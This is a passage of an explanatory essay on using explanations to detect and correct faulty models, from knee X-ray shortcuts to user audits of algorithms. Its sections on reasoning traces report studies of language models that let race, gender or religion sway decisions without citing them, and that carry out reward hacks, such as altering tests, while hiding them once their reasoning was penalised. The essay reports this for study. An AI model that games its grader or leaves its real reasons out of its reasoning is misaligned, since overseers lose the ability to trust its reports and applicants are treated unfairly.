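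With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so a reviewer who checked only for discrimination against women would have missed it.

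Three of the models wrote a justification before each decision. Karvonen and Marks checked these justifications with a keyword search and a GPT-4o review, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where Black and female candidates had a 10 to 11 percentage point advantage. For 63 résumés, the decision flipped when the demographic signal changed, but none of the reasoning traces for those résumés acknowledged the signal.

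If 5% of such traces acknowledged race or gender, the chance of finding none in 63 independent cases would be about 4%, so the true rate in this setting is probably below 5%. Some of the decisions may have been borderline and flipped by chance, in which case their traces omitted nothing. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap in interview rates, and there was no sign of that gap in the traces either.

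The models also responded to proxies. On résumés without names, they favoured candidates affiliated with two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the chart at least included a bar for the applicant's college, though few viewers recognised the college as a proxy.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors that influence a model's decisions but are missing from its written reasoning. A language model reads a few applications and lists features that might influence a decision. Software then writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and the model under test decides on both. A statistical test compares how often the decision flips in each direction. The software reports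 the feature as a hidden influence if significantly more flips go one way than the other and no more than 30% of the responses in the flipped cases cite the feature as a reason.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on a loan application with and without a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one version it wrote that the applicant's debt was too high for approval, and in the other that the same debt was acceptable because the applicant was otherwise creditworthy. It didn't cite religion in its written reasoning either time. Across 2,500 applications, mentioning a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 percentage points, and when the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion.

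Anyone reading either trace alone would have found a sensible discussion of debt. A reader can spot the fault only by comparing the two traces and knowing that the finances are identical.

When the software tested whether fluency in Spanish affected hiring, however, six of the seven models cited it in their traces too often for it to count as hidden. Only QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers without usually citing their fluency. Job applicants may list Spanish as a qualification, so a model can cite it without appearing biased. Race and religion are harder to present as qualifications, which may be why fewer traces cite them, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

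### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

A developer who receives complaints about odd reasoning may be tempted to train the model to stop writing it. In *reinforcement learning*, a common training method, the model produces many responses, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the grader penalises reasoning that mentions Musk, the model can score higher either by no longer relying on his opinions or by relying on them without mentioning him.

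OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warned that penalising "bad thoughts" can lead models to hide their intent. In its experiments, the penalty also failed to stop most misbehaviour. Google later measured the effect in a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty had accidentally reached the written reasoning. It published the findings in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the safety work on that model.

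The penalty was for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a trick instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the tests so the broken program passes. A model that relies on a hospital tag also scores well for the wrong reason.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

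Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking. The figures then imply roughly the following:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

A developer who counted hacks by reading traces would have seen a fall of about 10%. The actual number rose by about a quarter, because hacks that the traces didn't reveal roughly quadrupled.

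During training, models can change how they write about hacking for reasons other than the penalty, so Google looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which makes the penalty the likely cause. But this is one small run, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model or with a weaker penalty.

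Other accidents of this kind have done less visible damage. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen reasoning traces (also called chains of thought, or CoT) during some training of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear evidence that the traces had become less useful to monitors, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake with some of its models. OpenAI still expects that enough grading of this kind would make traces less informative, and continues to avoid it.

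Hiding the trace from the grader may not fully solve the problem. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in which a small model lost points for using certain words in its final output. The model writes its answer after its reasoning, so reasoning that avoids those words makes the answer more likely to avoid them too. Training then reinforces both, even though the penalty applied only to the answer.

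Users' complaints can create this pressure unintentionally. For example, 1,000 people might read in a trace that a chatbot consulted Musk's posts and click "thumbs down", which rates the whole response. If the developer adds those ratings to the next round of training, the training will reward the model for responses with nothing objectionable in the trace. If the model then stops mentioning Musk but still follows his opinions, the complaints will stop too, and the developer will take this as proof that the fix worked.

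It is safer for developers to keep complaints about traces out of the training signal and use them to decide what to investigate. Developers can then run a removal test on the suspected influence, correct the cause, and repeat the test to check the correction without relying on what the model writes about itself. Correcting a classifier through its explanations is different because a separate formula calculates the heatmap, whereas a language model writes its own trace.

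### What a clean trace is worth

A suspicious reasoning trace is a useful lead, but a clean one is only weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the decision. Suppose an irrelevant factor influences 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 decisions, and the trace mentions the factor in 40 of those cases and in 18 of the other 900. The factor then influenced about 69% of the decisions whose traces mention it (40 of 58). It also influenced about 6% of the decisions whose traces don't mention it (60 of 942), compared with 10% of all decisions.

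- Suspicious traces that are right: 40% of 100 = 40
- Suspicious traces that are wrong: 2% of 900 = 18
- Share of suspicious traces that are right: 40 ÷ 58 = about 69%
- Share of clean traces that hide an influence: 60 ÷ 942 = about 6%

A suspicious trace raises the probability of an improper influence from 10% to 69%, which is ample reason to investigate. But a clean trace lowers it only to 6%. By contrast, most of the heatmap alarms in the earlier regulator example were false.

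The 2% is a guess and may be too low. The standard test covers only answers that the cue changed, so it can't show how often a trace cites something that had no effect. A model might discuss a professor's opinion at length and then give the answer it would have given anyway. The 40% also varies greatly with the kind of influence. In a case like the hiring study, where none of the 63 traces cited the candidate's race or gender, a trace that doesn't cite them would leave the probability at about 10%.

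Users of finished products often have even less evidence, because many see only a summary of the trace. In *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that the company replaced the detailed reasoning in its AI Studio with a summary. A summary can omit the one line that would have made a user suspicious. If summaries omitted half of the suspicious mentions in the example, a user who saw nothing wrong would still have a probability of about 8% that the factor had influenced the decision, only slightly below the 10% she started with.

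## Experiments on correcting a model from feedback on its explanations

Suppose a radiographer reports that the arthritis model's heatmaps highlight the hospital tag, and a removal test confirms that the model relies on it. The developer can then change the training images, change the training objective, or edit the trained model. Each approach has worked in experiments. But some corrections make the explanations look right without changing the model's behavior much, so better heatmaps are poor evidence that a correction worked.

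### Adding counterexamples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turn a user's objection into new training examples:

1. The software picks an example, and the model classifies it.
2. The user sees the example, the model's answer and a LIME explanation.
3. If the answer is wrong, the user gives the right one. If the answer is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks it.
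4. The software makes copies of the example that differ only in the marked part, and gives them the same label.
5. The model trains again with the copies included, and the cycle repeats.

In the fourth step, the software can fill the marked part with random values, a different value, or the same part of another example from the same category. The last option would usually replace one hospital tag with another, because nine in ten images of arthritic knees have one.

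The researchers tested the method on 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten categories, with a small square added to a corner of each. The square's shade depended on the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network without corrections got 48% of the test pictures right. One counterexample for each training picture raised this to 82%, and more counterexamples raised it above 85%.

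This is close to a best case because the "user" was a program that marked every square correctly, whereas a developer may get a handful of reports from radiographers. The squares also appeared in every picture, so randomising their shade removed the clue. A tag that appears in only some pictures is harder to deal with because its absence is also a clue.

Suppose the arthritis model's training set has 500 arthritic and 500 healthy knees, with the tag on 450 of the arthritic ones and 50 of the healthy ones. Users can object to the tag only where they see it, so the software adds an untagged copy of each of the 450 tagged arthritic knees:

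| Training images | Arthritic | Healthy | Share arthritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, before | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| No tag, before | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Tag, after | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| No tag, after | 500 | 450 | 53% |

A missing tag no longer suggests a healthy knee, which should help at the second hospital. But a tag still suggests arthritis as strongly as before, so the model may keep misdiagnosing healthy patients from the clinic. The developer can fix this by also pasting tags onto copies of the 450 untagged healthy knees, a step no user's report would have suggested. This lowers the arthritic share of tagged images to 47%.

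Whether feedback works also depends on the model. In another test, Teso and Kersting used small grids of coloured squares that two rules classified equally well, and gave corrections that favoured one of the rules. A simple classifier designed to rely on few features moved towards that rule, but a similar one that spreads its weight over many features hardly changed.

### Penalising the explanation

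Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the images alone and change the *loss*, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log(ŷ_nk) + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log(ŷ_nk) )² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

- The first term rewards right answers. Here y_nk is 1 if image n belongs to category k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to that category. An image adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives the right category a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gives it 10%.
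- The second term penalises wrong reasons. A_nd is 1 if someone has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative ∂/∂x_nd measures how much a tiny change to that pixel would change the logarithms of the model's probabilities. The term is large when the model is sensitive to marked pixels.
- The third term discourages large internal weights θ_i, a common precaution in training.
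- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

The simplest kind of heatmap essentially displays the derivative in the second term, so the penalty directly darkens the marked pixels in that heatmap.

One experiment tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With every square marked, the network did about as well as the same network on digits without squares, which got 96% right.

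They also used coloured grids that could be classified by either of two rules. Their network always learned the rule about the corners, but it switched to the other rule when they penalised the use of the corners. The switch took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. Including marked images in every training batch reduced the number needed to 50.

Developers normally choose λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on *validation data*, images held back for this purpose. If those images contain the same shortcut, this procedure favours a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size, which doesn't require validation data free of the shortcut.

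### When the weight moves to another feature

A penalty on one feature leaves the model free to use an unmarked feature that carries the same information. Suppose the arthritis model adds up three features and answers "arthritis" if the score is above 3.5:

score = 1 × joint damage + 3 × tag + 1 × contrast

Joint damage is 2 in arthritic knees and 0 in healthy ones. The clinic's machine prints tags and produces high-contrast images, so tag and contrast are both 1 for its images and both 0 for images from the emergency department and the second hospital.

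The developer now penalises the model's use of the tag, which in a linear model like this one means adding a penalty proportional to the square of the tag's weight. Training can reduce that weight from 3 to 0 and raise the weight on contrast from 1 to 4. Tag and contrast always agree in the hospital's own images, so every score stays the same there and accuracy does not fall.

| Knee | Score before | Score after |
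|---|---|---|
| Arthritic, from the clinic | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 (arthritis) | 2 + 0 + 4 = 6 (arthritis) |
| The same image with the tag painted out | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 (healthy) | 2 + 0 + 4 = 6 (arthritis) |
| Healthy, from the clinic | 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 (arthritis) | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 (arthritis) |
| Arthritic, from the second hospital | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 (healthy) | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 (healthy) |

The explanation has improved, since the tag no longer contributes anything. The model also passes the removal test that exposed the fault. Yet it gives every real patient the same diagnosis as before, even when that diagnosis is wrong. If tag and contrast agreed in only 95% of the hospital's images, the scores would change only for the other 5%. A heatmap would also be unlikely to reveal the new shortcut, because contrast affects the whole image.

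Counterexamples can fail in the same way if the copies lack the tag but keep the clinic's contrast. Real images probably contain many such substitute cues. In the pneumonia study, the hospital could be identified from most individual regions of an X-ray.

### Suppressing the shortcut inside the network

Anders and colleagues, who also worked on finding accidental shortcuts, correct the network's internal activity instead. At each layer, a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and the tag shifts these numbers in a particular direction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains the method and a good way to find that direction, which is to subtract the average list for untagged images from the average list for tagged ones. All the images should come from patients with the same diagnosis, so that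 the difference doesn't include the effect of arthritis itself.

The developer then inserts an extra step after that layer:

a′ = a − (a · v − m) v

Here a is the image's list of numbers, v is the tag's direction scaled to length 1, a · v measures how far the image lies in that direction, and m is the average of a · v for untagged images. If a tagged knee image measures 5 and untagged ones average 1, the step moves it back by 4. An untagged knee image that measures about 1 hardly moves.

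This can remove features that nobody marked. In the three-feature example, tagged and untagged arthritic knees differ in both tag and contrast, so the direction includes both features and the step cancels them. All arthritic knees then score 2 and all healthy ones score 0. The developer still has to retrain the later layers, because the model would classify every knee as healthy with the old cut-off of 3.5.

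The method needs images of arthritic knees without the tag to compare with the tagged ones. It also assumes that the network represents the tag separately from the disease. If joint damage shifts the network's internal values partly in the same direction as the tag does, the extra step also removes some of the evidence of disease. A later variant replaces this step with further training that penalises the network's sensitivity to the tag's direction, much as Ross and colleagues penalise sensitivity to marked pixels.

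### Removing a concept and retraining

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then combines these scores into an answer. Such a model seems easy to correct, because the developer can delete "beach" if a user objects to it.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six graduate students in computer science to review models that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, or cats from dogs, and mark concepts that looked irrelevant. The concepts were patches of training images in one type of model and words in the other. The instructions explained shortcuts with the example of wolves and snow, so the study doesn't show whether users would notice a shortcut unprompted. On the bird task, pairs of students agreed on 98% of the image patches but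 only 51% of the worded concepts.

The table shows each model's accuracy on the bird task for the group it classified least accurately, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Correction | Image-patch concepts | Worded concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Delete the marked concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Delete them and retrain | 72.5% | 33.2% |
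| Delete, reweight, augment and retrain | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Deleting concepts roughly halved the worst-group accuracy of the model whose concepts were expressed in words. That model used only about 10 to 30 concepts, and Enouen and Galhotra suspect that it had ignored useful ones and relied on the background instead.

Ordinary retraining after the deletion caused the same problem as in the three-feature example. Before the correction, the most influential concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake". Afterward, they included "water", and "bamboo" had appeared among the concepts for landbirds. The training photographs still linked birds to backgrounds, so the model learned to rely on other concepts for the same backgrounds.

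The method in the last row, which Enouen and Galhotra call CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to work out which training images contain the shortcut. It then gives each image a weight, which for a simple yes-or-no cue comes to

weight = share of images expected if cue and answer were unrelated ÷ actual share

In the knee data, half of the images have the tag and half are arthritic, so 25% would be both if the two were unrelated. The actual share is 45%, so each tagged arthritic knee gets a weight of 25 ÷ 45 = 0.56. Untagged arthritic knees make up only 5% of the images, so each gets a weight of 25 ÷ 5 = 5. The 450 tagged arthritic knees then count as 250 images in total, as do the 50 untagged ones, and the tag no longer helps predict arthritis. CBDebug also adds pictures of deleted concepts to images with low weights, for instance bamboo to a photo of a waterbird on water. After this correction,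 the leading concepts were parts of birds.

CBDebug doubled the worded model's accuracy on its worst group, but only to chance level. Results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points for that model. Reweighting without the added pictures did slightly better, at 55.6%.

### Correction when counterexamples are scarce

A hospital with a strong shortcut in its data has few images that contradict it. Delzer and Bender recreated this problem in eight of the nine tests in their April 2026 comparison by using only 1,000 images with a strong shortcut. In four of these tests, 98% of the images with each answer had the cue that went with that answer. In the other four, this was true of only one answer, and the images with the other answer were split evenly. Each group that broke the pattern had eight training images and two validation images.

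They judged the corrected models by *average group accuracy*, which is the mean of the accuracies in four groups of test images, split by correct answer and by whether the cue is present. A model that only reads the tag gets all the tagged arthritic knees and untagged healthy knees right, and all the others wrong. Its average group accuracy is therefore 50%, although it scored 90% on the first hospital's test.

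Two of the five methods don't use explanations. One retrains only the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. The other, Group DRO, trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. Two more suppress or penalise the shortcut's direction, as described above.

The fifth, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, edits each image until the model changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the edit altered only the watermark on a photo of a face and the model now answers "smiling", the teacher says the correct answer has not changed. The method then adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

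The table gives average group accuracy in percent for six of the nine tests. In these runs, the researchers supplied the correct group labels to every method that needed them.

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Direction suppressed | Direction penalised | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
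| Smiling; boldness of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; sex | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint, linked to both answers | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint, linked to one answer | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle; its size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

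The counterfactual method, which Bender helped to develop, came first in six of the nine tests. Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. But the teacher in these experiments was another model, trained on data without the shortcut, and a developer who had such a model could use it instead of the faulty one. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 edited pictures for each set of 1,000 images.

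The follicle test is the most realistic because the shortcut arose naturally. Retraining the last layer did almost as well as the counterfactual method on this test, a difference of about two of the roughly 150 images. Every group had at least 93 training images, so retraining the last layer may mainly need more data.

Most of the methods require the developer to know which images contain the shortcut. To identify these images, the researchers used Spectral Relevance Analysis, the technique that had sorted the horse heatmaps into groups. It gave usable labels in only five of the nine tests. The labels for background brightness were almost perfect. In one version of the watermark test, it labelled 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six had one.

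To get even these labels, the researchers had to draw groups by hand on a map of the heatmaps, already knowing which shortcut they were looking for, because automatic grouping almost never worked. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results. In two datasets, the heatmaps fell into groups based on other features, a black bar in some tissue images and the background colour behind faces. These could also have been shortcuts, but the researchers didn't test them.

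Correcting a model with poor labels can make it less accurate. When the researchers penalised the shortcut's direction using labels from the clustered heatmaps, accuracy on the follicles fell to 68.8%, lower than the uncorrected model's.

With only two validation images in a group, it's also hard to tell which correction worked. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, and all of them guess at random on that group. Each has a one-in-four chance of getting both images right, so about five of the 20 will look perfect. Delzer and Bender found that validation results overestimated the performance of corrected models and sometimes led them to choose the wrong version.

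### Better heatmaps without better behaviour

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether training on explanations changes a model or only its heatmaps. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test, shortcuts were paired with garments at random.

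The experiments compared two ways of using an outline of the garment. The first penalises the model when its heatmap highlights anything outside the outline, or rewards it when the heatmap resembles the outline. The second uses the outline to edit the training images, for instance by adding copies that show only the garment.

Training on the heatmaps increased the share of importance that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Adding garment-only images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each correction by its score on the main test, so all of these accuracy gains are somewhat overstated. This makes the weak result for heatmap training more convincing, because the accuracy gain was small even when overstated.

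The researchers also measured

garment preference = accuracy with only the garment visible − accuracy with only the shortcut visible

A model that gets 70% right from the garment alone and 40% from the shortcut alone scores 30 points. Garment-only training raised this score most reliably when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly linked background. It helped less with the colour tint, because the tint also covers the garment and remains when the garment is cut out.

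In one case, with the corner square at 95%, combining all the methods improved accuracy, garment preference and the heatmaps. But the heatmaps became less faithful in a test that removed pixels in order of importance, probably because training had shifted the heatmaps towards the garment more than it had shifted the model's behaviour. The accidental penalty in Google's small training run had a similar effect. Hacking came up less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased.

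These results are much less encouraging than those of Ross and colleagues, whose penalty restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The tasks and networks were different, but the difference between the penalties may also matter. Ross and colleagues penalised the model's sensitivity to marked pixels, while Dembinsky and colleagues penalised the share of the heatmap outside the garment. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 4 to the garment and 4 to the shortcut. If training raises its sensitivity to the garment to 12, the shortcut's share falls from 50% to 25%, although the model is as sensitive to the shortcut as before.

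The researchers trained the model using simple gradient heatmaps. This also improved the explanations from closely related methods, but those from LIME and other methods that hide parts of the image improved less. A developer who checks a correction with the same kind of heatmap that training penalised will therefore tend to overestimate how well it worked.

### Correction while the data change

After deployment, the relationship between inputs and answers can change, which researchers call *concept drift*. Developers use software to detect it, for example by watching for a rise in errors. A shortcut can hide the change from this software.

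Suppose new exposure settings at the first hospital make joint damage harder to see. A model that relies on the joint's appearance falls from 85% accuracy to 75%, and the detector raises an alarm. The model that relies on tags stays at 90%, so there is no alarm. When the clinic later stops printing tags, the tag-based model's accuracy immediately drops to 50%.

Lalletti and Teso (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, propose a detector that asks an expert for help. At regular intervals, it compares the model's current explanations with earlier ones, since a change in what the model relies on may indicate drift. It also calculates how concentrated each explanation is:

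entropy = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is feature i's share of the total importance. With four equally important features, the entropy is 2. If one feature has 97% of the importance and the others have 1% each, it is about 0.24. A low value may mean that the model depends on a shortcut, so the software shows the expert an explanation and asks which features look spurious. It then adds training examples with those features randomised, following Teso and Kersting.

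In one experiment, the models classified 40,000 simple shapes by size, colour and form, and the correct rule changed three times. The researchers planted a spurious correlation that pushed the models towards ignoring size. A similar detector without the expert missed most of the changes. The detector with the expert's corrections caught more of them in time, though not all. It queried the expert at most 106 times in the 40,000 steps, and at most five times in a second experiment on electricity prices.

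These experiments are preliminary. Asking an expert only when importance is concentrated can lead to needless questions about a sound model that relies mainly on one good feature, and can miss a shortcut such as image contrast that is spread over thousands of pixels. The detector also received the correct answer for every example immediately, but a hospital may have to wait months for a firm diagnosis. Lalletti and Teso also point out that the spurious correlations may change, making the expert's advice out of date. For instance, if a hospital replaced its printed tag with a different marker, the model could learn to use that marker in the next round of training.

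### Checking that a correction worked

The developer needs test images in which the cue is absent or reversed, such as arthritic knees without tags and healthy knees with them. Editing only the tag isn't enough, because the corrected model in the three-feature example had switched to contrast and would still pass. Real untagged images from the emergency department would expose the fault, since they also differ from the clinic's images in contrast. Images from a hospital that supplied no training data are better still, because they may also lack spurious correlations that nobody has thought of.

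The developer should report results for each combination of cue and answer, and for each patient group, such as women and men, because an average can hide harm to one group. In the tissue test with the tint linked to one answer, the counterfactual method left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4%, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Each group also needs enough images for a reliable estimate. If the true accuracy is 80%, the accuracy measured on 60 images will usually be within about 10 percentage points of it, while the accuracy measured on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

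The search for new shortcuts should use a different kind of explanation from the one used in the correction. Ross and colleagues also describe a way to search without annotations. They train a series of models, penalising each new one for relying on the features that earlier ones used most, and an expert then compares the models' explanations. On the digits with grey squares, the second model did as well as a network trained on ordinary digits. Later models sometimes relied on the squares again, so an expert still has to choose among them.

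A good correction may lower the score on the developer's usual test, as it did for the Basque article-quality model. Dembinsky and colleagues often saw the usual test score fall when a model improved on the test with random shortcuts. New data from the same hospital will contain the same tags, so the developer has to repeat these checks after each round of retraining.

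## Studies of who reports, what they miss and what developers do

Developers can begin corrections like these only once they know something is wrong. Users can often report a single strange output, but most see too few decisions to notice group bias.

### What one user can see of group bias

Suppose a lender's model makes the wrong decision about 5% of men and 8% of women. A loan officer who handles 20 applications from each group can expect an average of 1.0 mistake about men and 1.6 about women. Random variation easily hides a difference that small. The table gives the chance of each outcome for this model and for one that is wrong about 6.5% of each group.

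| What the loan officer sees | Biased model | Even-handed model |
|---|---|---|
| More mistakes about women | 52% | 37% |
| The same number for both | 25% | 27% |
| More mistakes about men | 23% | 37% |

Nearly half of such officers would see no gap, or a gap in the wrong direction. The rest would see a gap in the right direction but couldn't conclude much from it, because more than a third of officers would see one even with a model that treats both groups equally.

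If 100 officers pool their records, they have 2,000 decisions per group, with about 100 mistakes about men and 160 about women. The standard error, which is the typical size of the differences that chance produces, is now

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0078

The gap of 0.03 is about four standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 10,000 tries. For a single officer, the same gap is 0.4 standard errors.

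Pooling works only if somebody knows which decisions were mistakes. A lender finds out about a bad approval when the borrower stops paying, but it doesn't find out about a wrongful refusal, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. The applicant may not know that the refusal was a mistake either. A job seeker whom the software never matched with a vacancy may not even know that there was a decision.

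Counting complaints doesn't solve the problem, because complaints have no denominator:

complaints = decisions × error rate × share of mistakes that people report

A developer sees the number of complaints and may know the number of decisions, but doesn't know the error rate or the share of mistakes that people report. If men report 20% of the 100 mistakes about them and women report 10% of the 160 about them, the developer receives 20 complaints from men and 16 from women. The model then appears to treat men worse, although it made more mistakes about women.

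In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) distinguish faults that a single instance can establish from those that require a comparison. One photograph was enough when Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", because the software should never do that to anyone. The researcher Latanya Sweeney needed a comparison after she searched for her own name and got an advertisement suggesting she had an arrest record. She had to search for many other names to learn whether the advertisements correlated with race.

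Occasionally a user can compare their result with someone else's. One technology entrepreneur found that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. That is a much better clue to bias than a single refusal, though it comes from only one couple.

### Users who investigate together

Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases in which people noticed a harmful pattern in a system they were using and looked into it. Typically, a user finds the pattern by accident and tells others, some of whom propose explanations and test them. Sometimes the company then changes something. Two of the cases show that the attention a complaint gets may have little to do with the strength of the evidence.

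Booking.com guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the site turned their answers into a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could confirm this by filling in the form. But guests couldn't talk to each other on the site, so they described this in their hotel reviews, and the problem got little publicity.

Small business owners on Yelp suspected that the review filter hid their good reviews after they declined to buy advertising. They had a forum, and their livelihoods were at stake. The dispute led to many lawsuits and much publicity, but nobody proved the bias, and the courts dismissed the case for lack of scientific evidence.

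The Yelp owners had the harder task because each could watch the reviews of only one business, while the accusation concerned a difference between businesses that advertised and businesses that didn't. Users of the same forum also discussed another explanation, that the filter removed reviews by people with few friends or no profile picture. Testing one explanation against the other would have required reviews from many businesses of both kinds, with similar reviewers. A forum can gather anecdotes quickly, but anecdotes from businesses that declined to advertise don't provide a comparison with those that did.

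Booking.com eventually lowered its minimum score to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves. Shen and colleagues think these changes were probably an indirect result of the complaints.

These cases came from searches of news and social media, so, like the published heatmap discoveries, they leave out the failures. The phrase "everyday users" also needs care, because by my count a researcher, engineer, programmer or technology entrepreneur started nine of the 15 cases. Sweeney is a professor of government and technology. People like her can test a suspicion properly and have an audience when they publish the results. The cases provide less evidence about what happens when someone without those advantages notices the same problem.

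Ordinary users know the place where the system is working. Shen and colleagues cite a team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in software that writes captions for images. After release, users told the team that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". In another case, a Persian speaker noticed that Google Translate turned "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. A developer could have tested for either fault in an afternoon if someone had thought of it.

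### How accurate the feedback is

People can notice a fault without describing it well enough to be useful. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues tested whether the order in which people see a model's errors makes their corrections worse, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*. Earlier research had suggested that people who see errors early come to distrust a model, while those who see good answers early rely on it too much.

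Researchers showed 713 people blurred photographs with a box marking where a model had supposedly found a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The model was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong.

In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60% of them. Some participants saw most of the wrong boxes in the first half, some saw most of them in the second half, and the rest saw them spread evenly throughout.

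| | Errors mostly early | Errors evenly spread | Errors mostly late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the true face area that participants' boxes covered | 76% | 75% | 76% |
| Overlap with the model's box when it was wrong and the image was difficult | 19% | 24% | 24% |

People who had seen many errors early were slightly less likely to agree with a wrong box on a difficult image. Pesenti and colleagues regard this 5-point difference as the only clear order effect. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. Regardless of what they had seen in the first session, their boxes covered 78% of the true face area in the second, and their agreement with the model did not differ significantly.

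Image difficulty mattered far more than order. In the first experiment, participants' boxes covered 88% of the face area on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. A developer collecting corrections would therefore do better to show difficult images to several people than to worry about the order.

These findings concern marking a fault, which is easier than recognising one. Participants knew from the instructions that the box should enclose the face, and everyone knows what a face looks like. Two in five boxes were wrong, so errors were frequent enough to keep participants paying attention. A radiographer might go months between heatmaps that reveal a fault, and no one has told her what a heatmap should highlight.

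Users may also report things that an explanation never showed. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that decides whether to raise a credit card limit. Participants mostly read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted information that wasn't there, they often invented an answer without realising it. For instance, they took a curve showing how the score changes with one feature as evidence of that feature's importance.

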